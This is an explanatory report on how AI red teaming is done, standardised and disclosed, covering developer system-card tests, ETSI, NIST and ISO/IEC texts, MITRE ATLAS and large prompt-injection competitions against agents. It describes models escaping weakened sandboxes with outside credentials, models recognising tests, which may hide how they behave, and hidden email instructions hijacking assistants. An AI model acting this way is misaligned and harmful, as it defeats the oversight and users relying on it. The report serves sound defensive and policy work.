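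To test for this, Anthropic had people use the model on difficult research tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), quotes the results. On a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. On a task about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

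Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. His complaint is fair, because the estimate of time saved had nearly doubled since the previous model, and a reader cannot tell whether another doubling would matter.

The safeguards for known weapons stayed in place. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, along with high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as writing exploits. An older, less capable model answers instead, so an attacker must get past the classifiers to benefit from Fable's extra ability in these subjects. The classifiers matter because, in June 2026, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced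 attackers if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, for which it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Yet in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These figures don't show whether the classifiers have stopped blocking harmless requests or now miss harmful ones. The claim of equal robustness therefore depends on how hard and how skilfully people tried to get past the safeguards of both versions.

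Anthropic has tried to measure its red team's skill. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal red-teaming method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that targeted its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Comparing a red team with outside attackers is a much better check than counting its hours, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

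The same release included a test of whether the model itself would break rules. Anthropic weakened a sandbox (an enclosed computing environment), ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in it, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models also generated statements that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

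### When developers judge themselves

The developer sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what the results mean, and it also earns money from the release. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, accepts that internal teams may have blind spots because of their organisation's biases.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on who writes the test. The company counts the threshold as crossed if, among other things, AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress. In July 2026 it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which does not include steady progress, but the choice also made the threshold harder to reach. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's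 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. People with extensive access to the same evidence can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the general objection that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Google DeepMind has drawn similar criticism. According to commentary on its April update, the stronger security standard is welcome, but the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The company commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it to decide when that is.

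Developers have several replies. Anthropic argues that fixed tests become outdated, because they can miss new risks or raise alarms far below the level that matters. It also argues that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then determine the pace of AI development. Giving outsiders privileged access also creates a security risk. As checks, Anthropic shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and has an outside firm review each year whether it followed its procedures. Outside review of a report's substance is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, requests a review.

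GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The argument that tests age is a good reason not to fix the methods in advance. But a company could design new attacks for every model and still write down, before the red team starts, which result would delay the launch. The argument about competitors is a reason to release a model despite a bad result, but it doesn't bear on who should interpret that result. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, and that until governments arrange this, auditors and standards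 bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Those reviewers would first need to agree on what a competent red team has to do.

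## What do standards and official guidance ask of a red team?

Standards bodies and government agencies want companies to test AI systems for security weaknesses, but leave most decisions about a red team to the company. None of their published texts sets a result that a system must achieve. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards organisations, requires security testing from anyone who claims to follow it, but never mentions red teaming. The US agency NIST suggests red teaming without requiring it. ISO/IEC's red-teaming specification is still at an early stage.

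### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from which ETSI developed its standard, uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, and "may" for something that an organisation is able to do. For example, developers "should" keep a log of changes to a system's standing instructions, and "may" show it to the organisations that use the system.

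The code is voluntary, so even "shall" applies only to an organisation that has chosen to follow it. The seller of an email assistant can truthfully claim conformity if it skips a "should", but not if it skips a "shall". ETSI uses the same verbs, and its drafting rules prohibit "must" except in direct citations.

### ETSI's baseline

The UK government consulted on its code from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. It published the code in January 2025, intending from the start to turn it into an international standard through ETSI. ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification that April, with 13 principles divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. On 8 December 2025, ETSI adopted a revised version as a European Standard.

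National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it. Companies are free to ignore the standard. Estonia's edition, valid since 31 December 2025, has no directive or regulation listed for it.

The standard covers an AI system from design to disposal, and its ninth principle deals with testing. ETSI distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who put it to use in their own organisation. For the email assistant, the seller is the developer and a bank that installs it is the operator. The main provisions on testing are these:

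- Developers shall ensure that everything they release has gone through testing as part of a security assessment.
- Operators shall test the system before they deploy it, with the developer's support.
- Both shall re-run evaluations on any released model that they intend to use.
- Both should use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems.
- Developers should share their findings with operators.
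- Developers should check whether a model's outputs let people reconstruct its private workings or training data, or gain unintended influence over the system.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

ETSI only recommends that testers be independent, so the seller's own engineers could do all the compulsory testing before release. It also sets no minimum for the testers' time, skill or access. A short run of well-known attacks might count as a security assessment, although briefly trying a list of offensive words probably would not.

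ETSI is stricter about security threats that developers cannot resolve. Developers must tell operators about them, and operators must tell users. The seller of the email assistant could therefore conform without disclosing a flaw it had repaired, but it would have to disclose that hidden instructions in an email can still mislead the model. This rule doesn't stop a release, but it gives the bank a chance to refuse the product or restrict what the assistant can do. Most company frameworks have no such rule.

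ETSI requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failures. This does not set a clear pass mark, because ETSI does not specify which attacks, or how often the system has to withstand them. It also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite any controls, and lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their "corporate risk tolerance". Taken literally, the provision would rule out the email assistant, because the assistant has to read untrusted messages. An assessor would have to accept reasonable defences and decide what counts as reasonable.

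ETSI has planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate systems against the standard. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reported that the specification was still in development in January 2026 and that the UK government would soon update its code to match ETSI's text. The differences between the code and the standard matter little for testing, because their versions of the ninth principle are almost identical.

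Some readers overstate how much red teaming the ETSI standard calls for. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes red teaming as an ongoing responsibility and states that ETSI requires organisations to treat major updates as new releases, but ETSI only recommends this. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming and so benefits from a strict reading. He may still be right about the practical effect, since he expects the standard to influence auditors and buyers, who can ask for more than the text requires.

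### Where ETSI does mention red teaming

In May 2025, ETSI published a separate guide to the baseline, which mentions red teaming. According to the UK government's web page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government commissioned the original guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads a well-known list of weaknesses in language-model applications. The guide's measures are examples, and a company can conform to the standard without using any of them.

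ETSI's guide works through four imaginary products, and the recommended testers differ for each:

- A company with a chatbot adds prompt injection through uploaded PDF files to its annual penetration test, and hires accredited outside testers.
- The makers of a fraud detector include attempts to disguise fraudulent transactions in their penetration tests, also with outside testers.
- A company offering a large language model to others has teams from several disciplines attack it, looking for jailbreaks, bias and memorised training data. It also employs a reputable outside red team.
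- A small organisation releasing an open model does some light red teaming itself and invites volunteers from the open-source community, adding paid experts if it can afford them.

Fitting the effort to the organisation in this way is sensible, but the effort does not always match the danger. People can do as much harm by misusing a small developer's open model as a large developer's, and neither developer can recall copies people have already downloaded.

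The guide also uses "red teaming" narrowly. ETSI recommends penetration testing for the AI system and red teaming for models, which is almost the reverse of how Fabian and Crisp at Google use the terms. The email assistant most resembles ETSI's chatbot, so a seller following the guide would commission a penetration test and might never ask anyone to pursue a goal such as stealing the contract from the manager's mailbox. This part of the guide cites the paper by Feffer and colleagues, who warned that the term "red teaming" covers too much.

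### NIST's suggested actions

Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called on NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" before public release. That order no longer applies, and NIST's main guidance on AI risk is voluntary.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes outcomes for an organisation to aim at, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation evaluates and documents how well its tests work. In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which lists "suggested actions" for reaching the outcomes.

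Several of these actions involve a red team. NIST suggests adversarial testing "at a regular cadence" to find vulnerabilities and possible misuse, including attempts to fool techniques that show where content came from. It lists red teaming, alongside field testing and user feedback, as a way to monitor whether safeguards and other risk controls work. It also suggests testing any outside model that the organisation uses in a way the initial tests did not cover, and reassessing a model after fine-tuning. The seller of the email assistant, for example, would need more than its old red-team report if it retrained its model on a law firm's letters.

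NIST's most demanding suggestion is that an organisation estimate the error in each metric before deployment and show that the metric measures what it is supposed to. Suppose a program scores the assistant's replies to 10,000 hostile emails and marks 200 of them as failures. If the program wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless replies, about half of those 200 are false alarms. The program could also have missed real failures, so the seller would need people to check a sample of both the flagged and unflagged replies before reporting a failure rate.

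NIST's profile also suggests how organisations could respond to a bad result. If the risks are within their tolerance, they would document the trade-offs and decisions behind a release. If the risks exceed it, they would reduce them, transfer them to someone else or avoid them. NIST also suggests writing down specific criteria for switching a system off. A company that did all of this would have a rule to apply when a red team reports an unfixed weakness, which many company frameworks do not provide. However, each company would choose its own tolerance, so one with a high tolerance could follow every suggestion and still release a system that is easy to attack.

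NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction concerns the framework, but NIST could make the same change to the profile, where it links its suggestion of regular adversarial testing to information security and information integrity risks. Information integrity risks include misinformation, so companies would then have less official encouragement to test for it. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

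NIST is developing more specific guidance on cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq describe it as a step before an initial public draft, so its wording may still change. According to NIST, participants at a January 2026 workshop raised the need for consistent AI terms and the difficulty of keeping the profile stable as the technology changes. NIST also reported there on its "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

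NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is a programme of work on standards for agents, so a company cannot conform to it as it would to a standard.

### The ISO/IEC specification on red teaming

ISO/IEC is writing the only formal standards document in this group devoted to red teaming. The scope of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (TS 42119-7) covers all types of AI system. It includes identifying risks, objectives and routes of attack; planning and carrying out an assessment; documenting and reporting findings; and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. The scope does not mention a minimum level of independence for testers or an acceptable result, though the committee could add either.

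The project has been at stage 20.00, "new project registered", since 15 April 2025. National bodies still have to comment and vote before it can reach ISO/IEC's stage 60, publication. DIN lists a joint working group of the committees for AI and for software and systems engineering as responsible.

The software engineers bring an existing process. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series covers how to test any kind of software, and the new specification will follow it "as appropriate". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains that the series describes testing at three levels. For the email assistant, they might work as follows:

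- Organisation: the seller adopts a policy that a red team will attack every product with access to private mail.
- Test management: a manager sets the scope, budget and rules of one exercise, follows its progress and reports the result.
- Dynamic testing: the testers set up an imitation mailbox, send it hostile emails and record what the assistant does.

Much ordinary software testing uses cases written in advance to check whether a program does what it should. A red team has to improvise, because it learns from each attempt what to try next. The 29119 process allows for unscripted testing, so it is compatible with red teaming. Following the series would mainly mean keeping better records. Testers could still follow hunches, but they would have to document each attack in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

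Coverage is harder to measure. In ordinary testing, it is the share of a defined set, such as the lines of a program, that the tests have exercised. Nobody has a complete list of the emails that might deceive a language model, so a red team cannot say it has tried 80% of them. It could report coverage of known attack types or of the routes into the mailbox, but either figure might make the testing look more complete than it is.

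### How the related ISO/IEC documents fit together

Part 2 of the 42119 series, the published overview, takes a risk-based approach: testers first identify what could go wrong, then choose tests to match. It turns some of the content of the 29119 standards on test processes and documentation into requirements. It also covers tests of data quality and models, which many software testers would not otherwise think to run.

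ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover assessing the quality, including the safety, of generative AI systems that take text prompts and produce text. It uses red teaming as one method and builds on part 7. Singapore proposed it, according to Indiplomacy (2026), and the committee was due to discuss it at a meeting there in April 2026. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at stage 20.00, like part 7, so both documents are unfinished. Part 8 might cover only some of the email assistant's functions, because summarising a message produces text but sending one is an action.

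In the scopes, ISO/IEC describes parts 2 and 8 as containing "requirements and guidance", but part 7, the red-teaming specification, as containing guidance, with "recommendations" on how to fit red teaming into the life cycle. If the committee keeps to that plan, a company could follow part 7, but an auditor would find few requirements in it to check. A contract could still make the guidance binding, for example by requiring the seller to follow a named chapter.

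The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, and the 42119 series can supply the methods for the tests involved.

### Industry lists and methods

Standards bodies also rely on documents from outside the formal standards process. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes a "Top 10" list of weaknesses in language-model applications and a guide to red teaming generative AI. Both are voluntary. ETSI's guide recommends the Top 10 as a starting point for testing the chatbot and as part of the scope for outside testers. The list helps teams avoid missing common problems, but two teams could both test "against the Top 10" with very different levels of effort.

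MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is trying to make the attacks used in testing comparable. It objects that organisations test models with informal collections of jailbreaks, so their results do not measure the same thing. Its version 0.7 method for jailbreak testing begins with a taxonomy that sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how they manipulate the model. Each attack belongs in exactly one category, and testers follow documented rules to generate several variants for each mechanism.

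Testers then send the model the same requests with and without the jailbreak, to separate the jailbreak's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests without the jailbreak and 850 with it, the jailbreak has lowered the refusal rate by 13 percentage points.

MLCommons also recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each type of attack. The judge, usually a program, decides whether an attack worked, and its overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. A judge that is right 97% of the time on most attacks, but only half the time on a type that makes up 4% of the tests, would still be right about 95% of the time overall. An attacker who used that type would often succeed without the benchmark showing it.

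The method covers only jailbreaks that a user attempts in a single message. It excludes attacks that overcome a model's safeguards over a long conversation and attacks that hide instructions in an email for the assistant to read. MLCommons states that the release is not a benchmark, and the release sets no minimum score.

### The requirements compared

The table shows how strict each text's requirements are. An organisation can follow a text without doing what an entry marked "suggested" or "example" describes.

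| Text | Who tests | When | Against what | What to record or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard EN 304 223 | Developers and operators (shall), independent testers (should) | Before release and before deployment (shall), after a major update (should) | Security threats in general (shall), leaks and unintended influence through outputs (should) | Threats that developers cannot resolve (shall), other findings (should) |
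| ETSI guide TR 104 128 | In-house staff, accredited testers, a hired red team or volunteers, depending on the product (example) | Before release and periodically (example) | Threats that the organisation has identified for its product, and OWASP's lists (example) | Reports for operators, and a public summary for an open model (example) |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | The organisation, with outside advice on emerging risks (suggested) | Regularly, and after fine-tuning (suggested) | Vulnerabilities, misuse and unintended outputs (suggested) | Trade-offs, decisions and results behind a release (suggested) |
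| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, in development | Not specified in the scope | At points in the life cycle that the text will recommend | Risks and routes of attack that the team identifies (guidance) | Findings, under procedures that the text will describe (guidance) |
| MLCommons jailbreak method | Anyone building or running a benchmark | Not specified | Single-message jailbreaks, sorted by mechanism | Attack code, settings and rules for choosing variants |

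A company could conform to the ETSI standard with only in-house tests before release and a notice about any threats it could not resolve. It could do even less and still call its work "informed by" NIST's guidance, since the guidance requires nothing. A buyer who wants a real red-team exercise therefore has to write the missing details into the contract, including the attacker's goal, the testers' independence and the time they will have.

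### Process and pass mark

A process standard specifies what testers must do, while a pass mark specifies what results the tests must produce. Suppose a skilled and independent team attacks the email assistant for a month, steals the contract in 60 of 200 attempts and writes an excellent report. The seller would satisfy a process standard for red teaming but fail a pass mark that allowed, say, two successes in 200.

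The published texts in the table all concern processes or measurement methods. ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand" attacks comes closest to specifying a result.

This caution is sensible because a pass mark means little unless it also fixes the number and kind of attacks. A short test can miss an attack that seldom works. If the rule were that no attack may succeed, a seller whose red team made ten attempts could pass while another seller with the same product failed because its team made 100. Such a rule would therefore give sellers a reason to test less thoroughly.

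If a standard lists specific test emails, developers can train the model to resist those emails without making it much harder to attack in other ways. The list also goes out of date, and formal standards take years to revise. A single threshold for successful attacks would also suit some products badly. One success in 1,000 attempts might be tolerable for an assistant that only suggests subject lines, but alarming for one that can send a bank's confidential files.

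Without a pass mark, a buyer who learns that two products have both "undergone red teaming" cannot tell which is safer. The seller can also wait to see the results before deciding what counts as good enough. Standards bodies could prevent this by requiring each company to write down its own pass mark before the exercise starts, along with the attacks, the number of attempts and the person who may grant an exception. They would not need to choose a universal number. NIST already makes related suggestions about risk tolerance and switch-off criteria, and making these mandatory would give auditors something definite to check.

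A pass mark can also be relative. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep its weapons classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. A relative mark avoids having to decide how much robustness is enough in absolute terms, and testers can update the attacks as long as they use the same ones on both versions. But the mark is only as demanding as the version chosen for comparison, and an old safeguard may be a poor guide to what a more capable model needs.

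Any of these limits would depend on an agreed process. The seller and the bank cannot enforce a maximum of two successes in 200 attempts until they agree on what counts as an attempt and a success. Suppose the assistant drafts a message with the contract attached but waits for the manager to approve it. The seller could reasonably count this as a failed attack and the bank as a successful one.

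## How do red-team findings reach published standards?

Companies seldom publish a red team's full report, so people who write standards mostly work from findings with company secrets removed and similar findings grouped together. Each of these steps makes the findings useful to more people but removes some of the supporting evidence.

### From one email to a rule

Suppose a red team hides an instruction in an email, and the email assistant forwards the manager's contract in 12 of 40 attempts. The finding could reach a standard, and then another red team, as follows.

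| Step | What exists at this point | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A log of 40 attempts, with the emails and the assistant's actions | None, but few people can read it |
| Removal of confidential detail | An account of an unnamed assistant that forwarded a private file | The emails, the product's name and often the success rate |
| Attack class | Prompt injection through content that a model reads | How much harm the attack could do in this product |
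| Control or test | Advice to require approval before an assistant sends a file, or a test of whether it asks | How well the control worked for the company that tried it |
| Consensus | A draft that committee members have argued over and voted on | Time, and any requirement that too many members oppose |
| Published text | A requirement to test for security threats before release | The committee's reasons, and the threats it left out |
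| Checklist | A line in another red team's plan | The first team's freedom to improvise |

Security teams already use CVE numbers to identify individual flaws in specific products and CWE numbers to identify types of weakness, such as failing to check input. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI weaknesses that nobody can fully repair. A team would record the attack class, then list each way of carrying it out as a separate vulnerability.

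Losing an attack's success rate probably does the most damage to standards. A committee may know only that prompt injection made an assistant forward a file. It cannot tell whether the attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts or one of 4,000, so it can require companies to test for the attack but has little basis for setting a pass mark. This may be one reason published standards concentrate on process.

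Findings do not always take these steps in order, and it is hard to find a public record of one that completed them all.

### The threat matrix that became MITRE ATLAS

In autumn 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix ("ML" stands for machine learning). IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch were among the 11 contributing organisations. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Each column lists techniques for one tactic, such as reconnaissance.

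Microsoft wrote that it and MITRE had "seeded" the matrix with attacks they had vetted as effective against production systems. That could suggest that red teams supplied most of the content, but the case studies point to a wider mix of sources. The original file from MITRE lists seven:

- An outside researcher got into the source code of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because of a configuration mistake.
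- Two researchers reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full version.
- Researchers got malicious emails past a filter made by the security company Proofpoint.
- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages.
- Microsoft's Azure red team attacked one of the company's own cloud services.
- Bosch staff copied a model from one of the company's own systems and then deceived the system.
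- MITRE planned an entry on physical objects that fool AI systems, but had not yet written it.

Only one of the six finished entries explicitly describes a red-team exercise. Another describes a Bosch "research exercise" that was much like one. The other four came from outside researchers or the public. Red teams may have had more influence on the list of techniques, since Microsoft also drew on its own experience, including its finding that attackers combine phishing with attacks on the model. However, readers cannot tell which techniques came from that experience.

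The Azure case shows how much detail confidentiality removes from a published finding. Microsoft's team used a valid account to find the model's file and training data, prepared deceptive inputs offline, and then used them successfully against the live service. Microsoft did not name the service, count the failed attempts or state whether anyone fixed the weakness. The entry is still useful because it combines ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model, which the research papers that Sinha and colleagues reviewed do not.

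According to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined the project in spring 2021 for its second version, which MITRE renamed ATLAS. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) reported 15 case studies. The total was 33 by September 2025, and EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, put it at 57 in 2026.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from the Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with more than 20 new case studies and at least 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Its contributors include Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. ATLAS now has monthly releases. It can change that quickly because it is a catalogue that sets no requirements, so national standards bodies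 don't have to vote on it.

In September 2025, MITRE also began to label techniques by the evidence for them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. A red team can therefore move a technique from "feasible" to "demonstrated" by showing that it works on a realistic system. The label does not show how often the attack worked or what defences it had to overcome.

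Red teams can run attacks based on the findings recorded in ATLAS. MITRE (2023) describes plug-ins that add ATLAS techniques to CALDERA, its tool for imitating attackers, and Secure AI has since drafted playbooks for prompt injection against company chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining techniques from ATLAS and ATT&CK so that an exercise covers both the model and the network around it. Scenarios become easier to design because the team imitates known threats instead of inventing them. But MITRE warned in 2020 that the matrix contained only known attacks and did not rank them by risk. A team that tested only the listed attacks would miss new ones.

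### Google and the Coalition for Secure AI

Google brought SAIF to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which it launched with other companies on 18 July 2024. The coalition is a project of OASIS Open, a standards consortium. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) called SAIF "just the first step" and argued that any industry framework needs a forum where companies can put it into practice together. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) complained of a patchwork of often inconsistent guidelines and standards.

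On 16 September 2025, Google donated SAIF data, including the risk map, to CoSAI. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) mentions risks such as data poisoning and prompt injection, but not red-team reports. CoSAI thus received general risks and controls, and the announcement does not indicate which came from red-team findings. By November, CoSAI (2025) had matched 15 risks and eight controls to outside frameworks on a "best-effort" basis. This helps a company that already uses another framework find the related SAIF risks and controls, though a match does not mean that the two texts require the same thing.

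CoSAI has published steadily since then, but none of the publications below is a guide to red teaming. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced guidance on responding to AI incidents and on signing model files so that users can detect tampering. CoSAI's review of its second year (2026) also lists papers on the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), managing agents' identities and dividing responsibility for security, and a report on swarms of agents.

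They are not formal standards either, but CoSAI requires contributors to sign a licence agreement that it says would allow its work to go through OASIS's standards process and perhaps on to ISO. Any requirement based on Google's material would then still have to pass a vote.

### A competition to hijack AI agents

Competitions can produce findings that don't depend on a company choosing to release them. In 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents built on 22 models, more than 60,000 of which caused policy violations. Gray Swan (2025) announced in April that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, had joined as a co-judge.

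A second competition, late that year, focused on instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use software tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an attack hidden in a marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A program checked the actions, and a language model scored the reply.

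Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even the strongest model tested failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

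The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, because participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure as the overall success rate.

Some of the conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. Real attackers could do better by adapting over several exchanges, which the rules did not allow. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

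The organisers later tried successful attacks on other models, which produced the most useful result for standards. The 44 attacks in their sample that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on which other model they were tried on. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and across nine models. That range is good evidence of a general attack class, because a flaw peculiar to one product would not transfer so widely. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and that designers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling them.

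Each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights, while CAISI and the UK institute received all the data. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. Withholding the rest is a sensible precaution, but anyone drafting a standard from public data would have only about 1% of the successful attacks, and these are among the least dangerous.

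The effect on official guidance has been modest so far. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI says it plans to use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security measurements, but it names no standard that will change. The competition has had a more direct effect on testing. According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the competition again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection includes it among the evaluations of its Beam model, so the findings have returned to developers as a test without first going through a standards committee.

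### How outsiders report what they find

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a competition has fewer options. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, wait a few months for a fix and then publish. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has handled such reports since 1988, including reports of flaws that affect several companies.

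In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that AI companies have not adopted this practice for jailbreaks. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report one. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies use bug bounties that researchers can join only if they are accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. The agreements also do not make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Each company grades the findings itself, using criteria that researchers often cannot see.

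Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They concede that understaffing or disorganisation could also explain the silence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional stake in how companies treat outside testers. But the terms he and Barton-Cooper quote support their main complaint whatever the companies' motives.

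No developer seems to have answered the essay directly, but Google had already explained its position. It believes a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a method and got no acknowledgement. Google's point about slow repairs has some merit, and Sinha and colleagues agree that many AI weaknesses lack a known fix, but they draw the opposite conclusion and recommend longer disclosure periods and more coordination.

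Anthropic has shown that a more open channel is possible. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to government intervention, the company began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks on that model without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may share their findings with other affected companies, and may publish them once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

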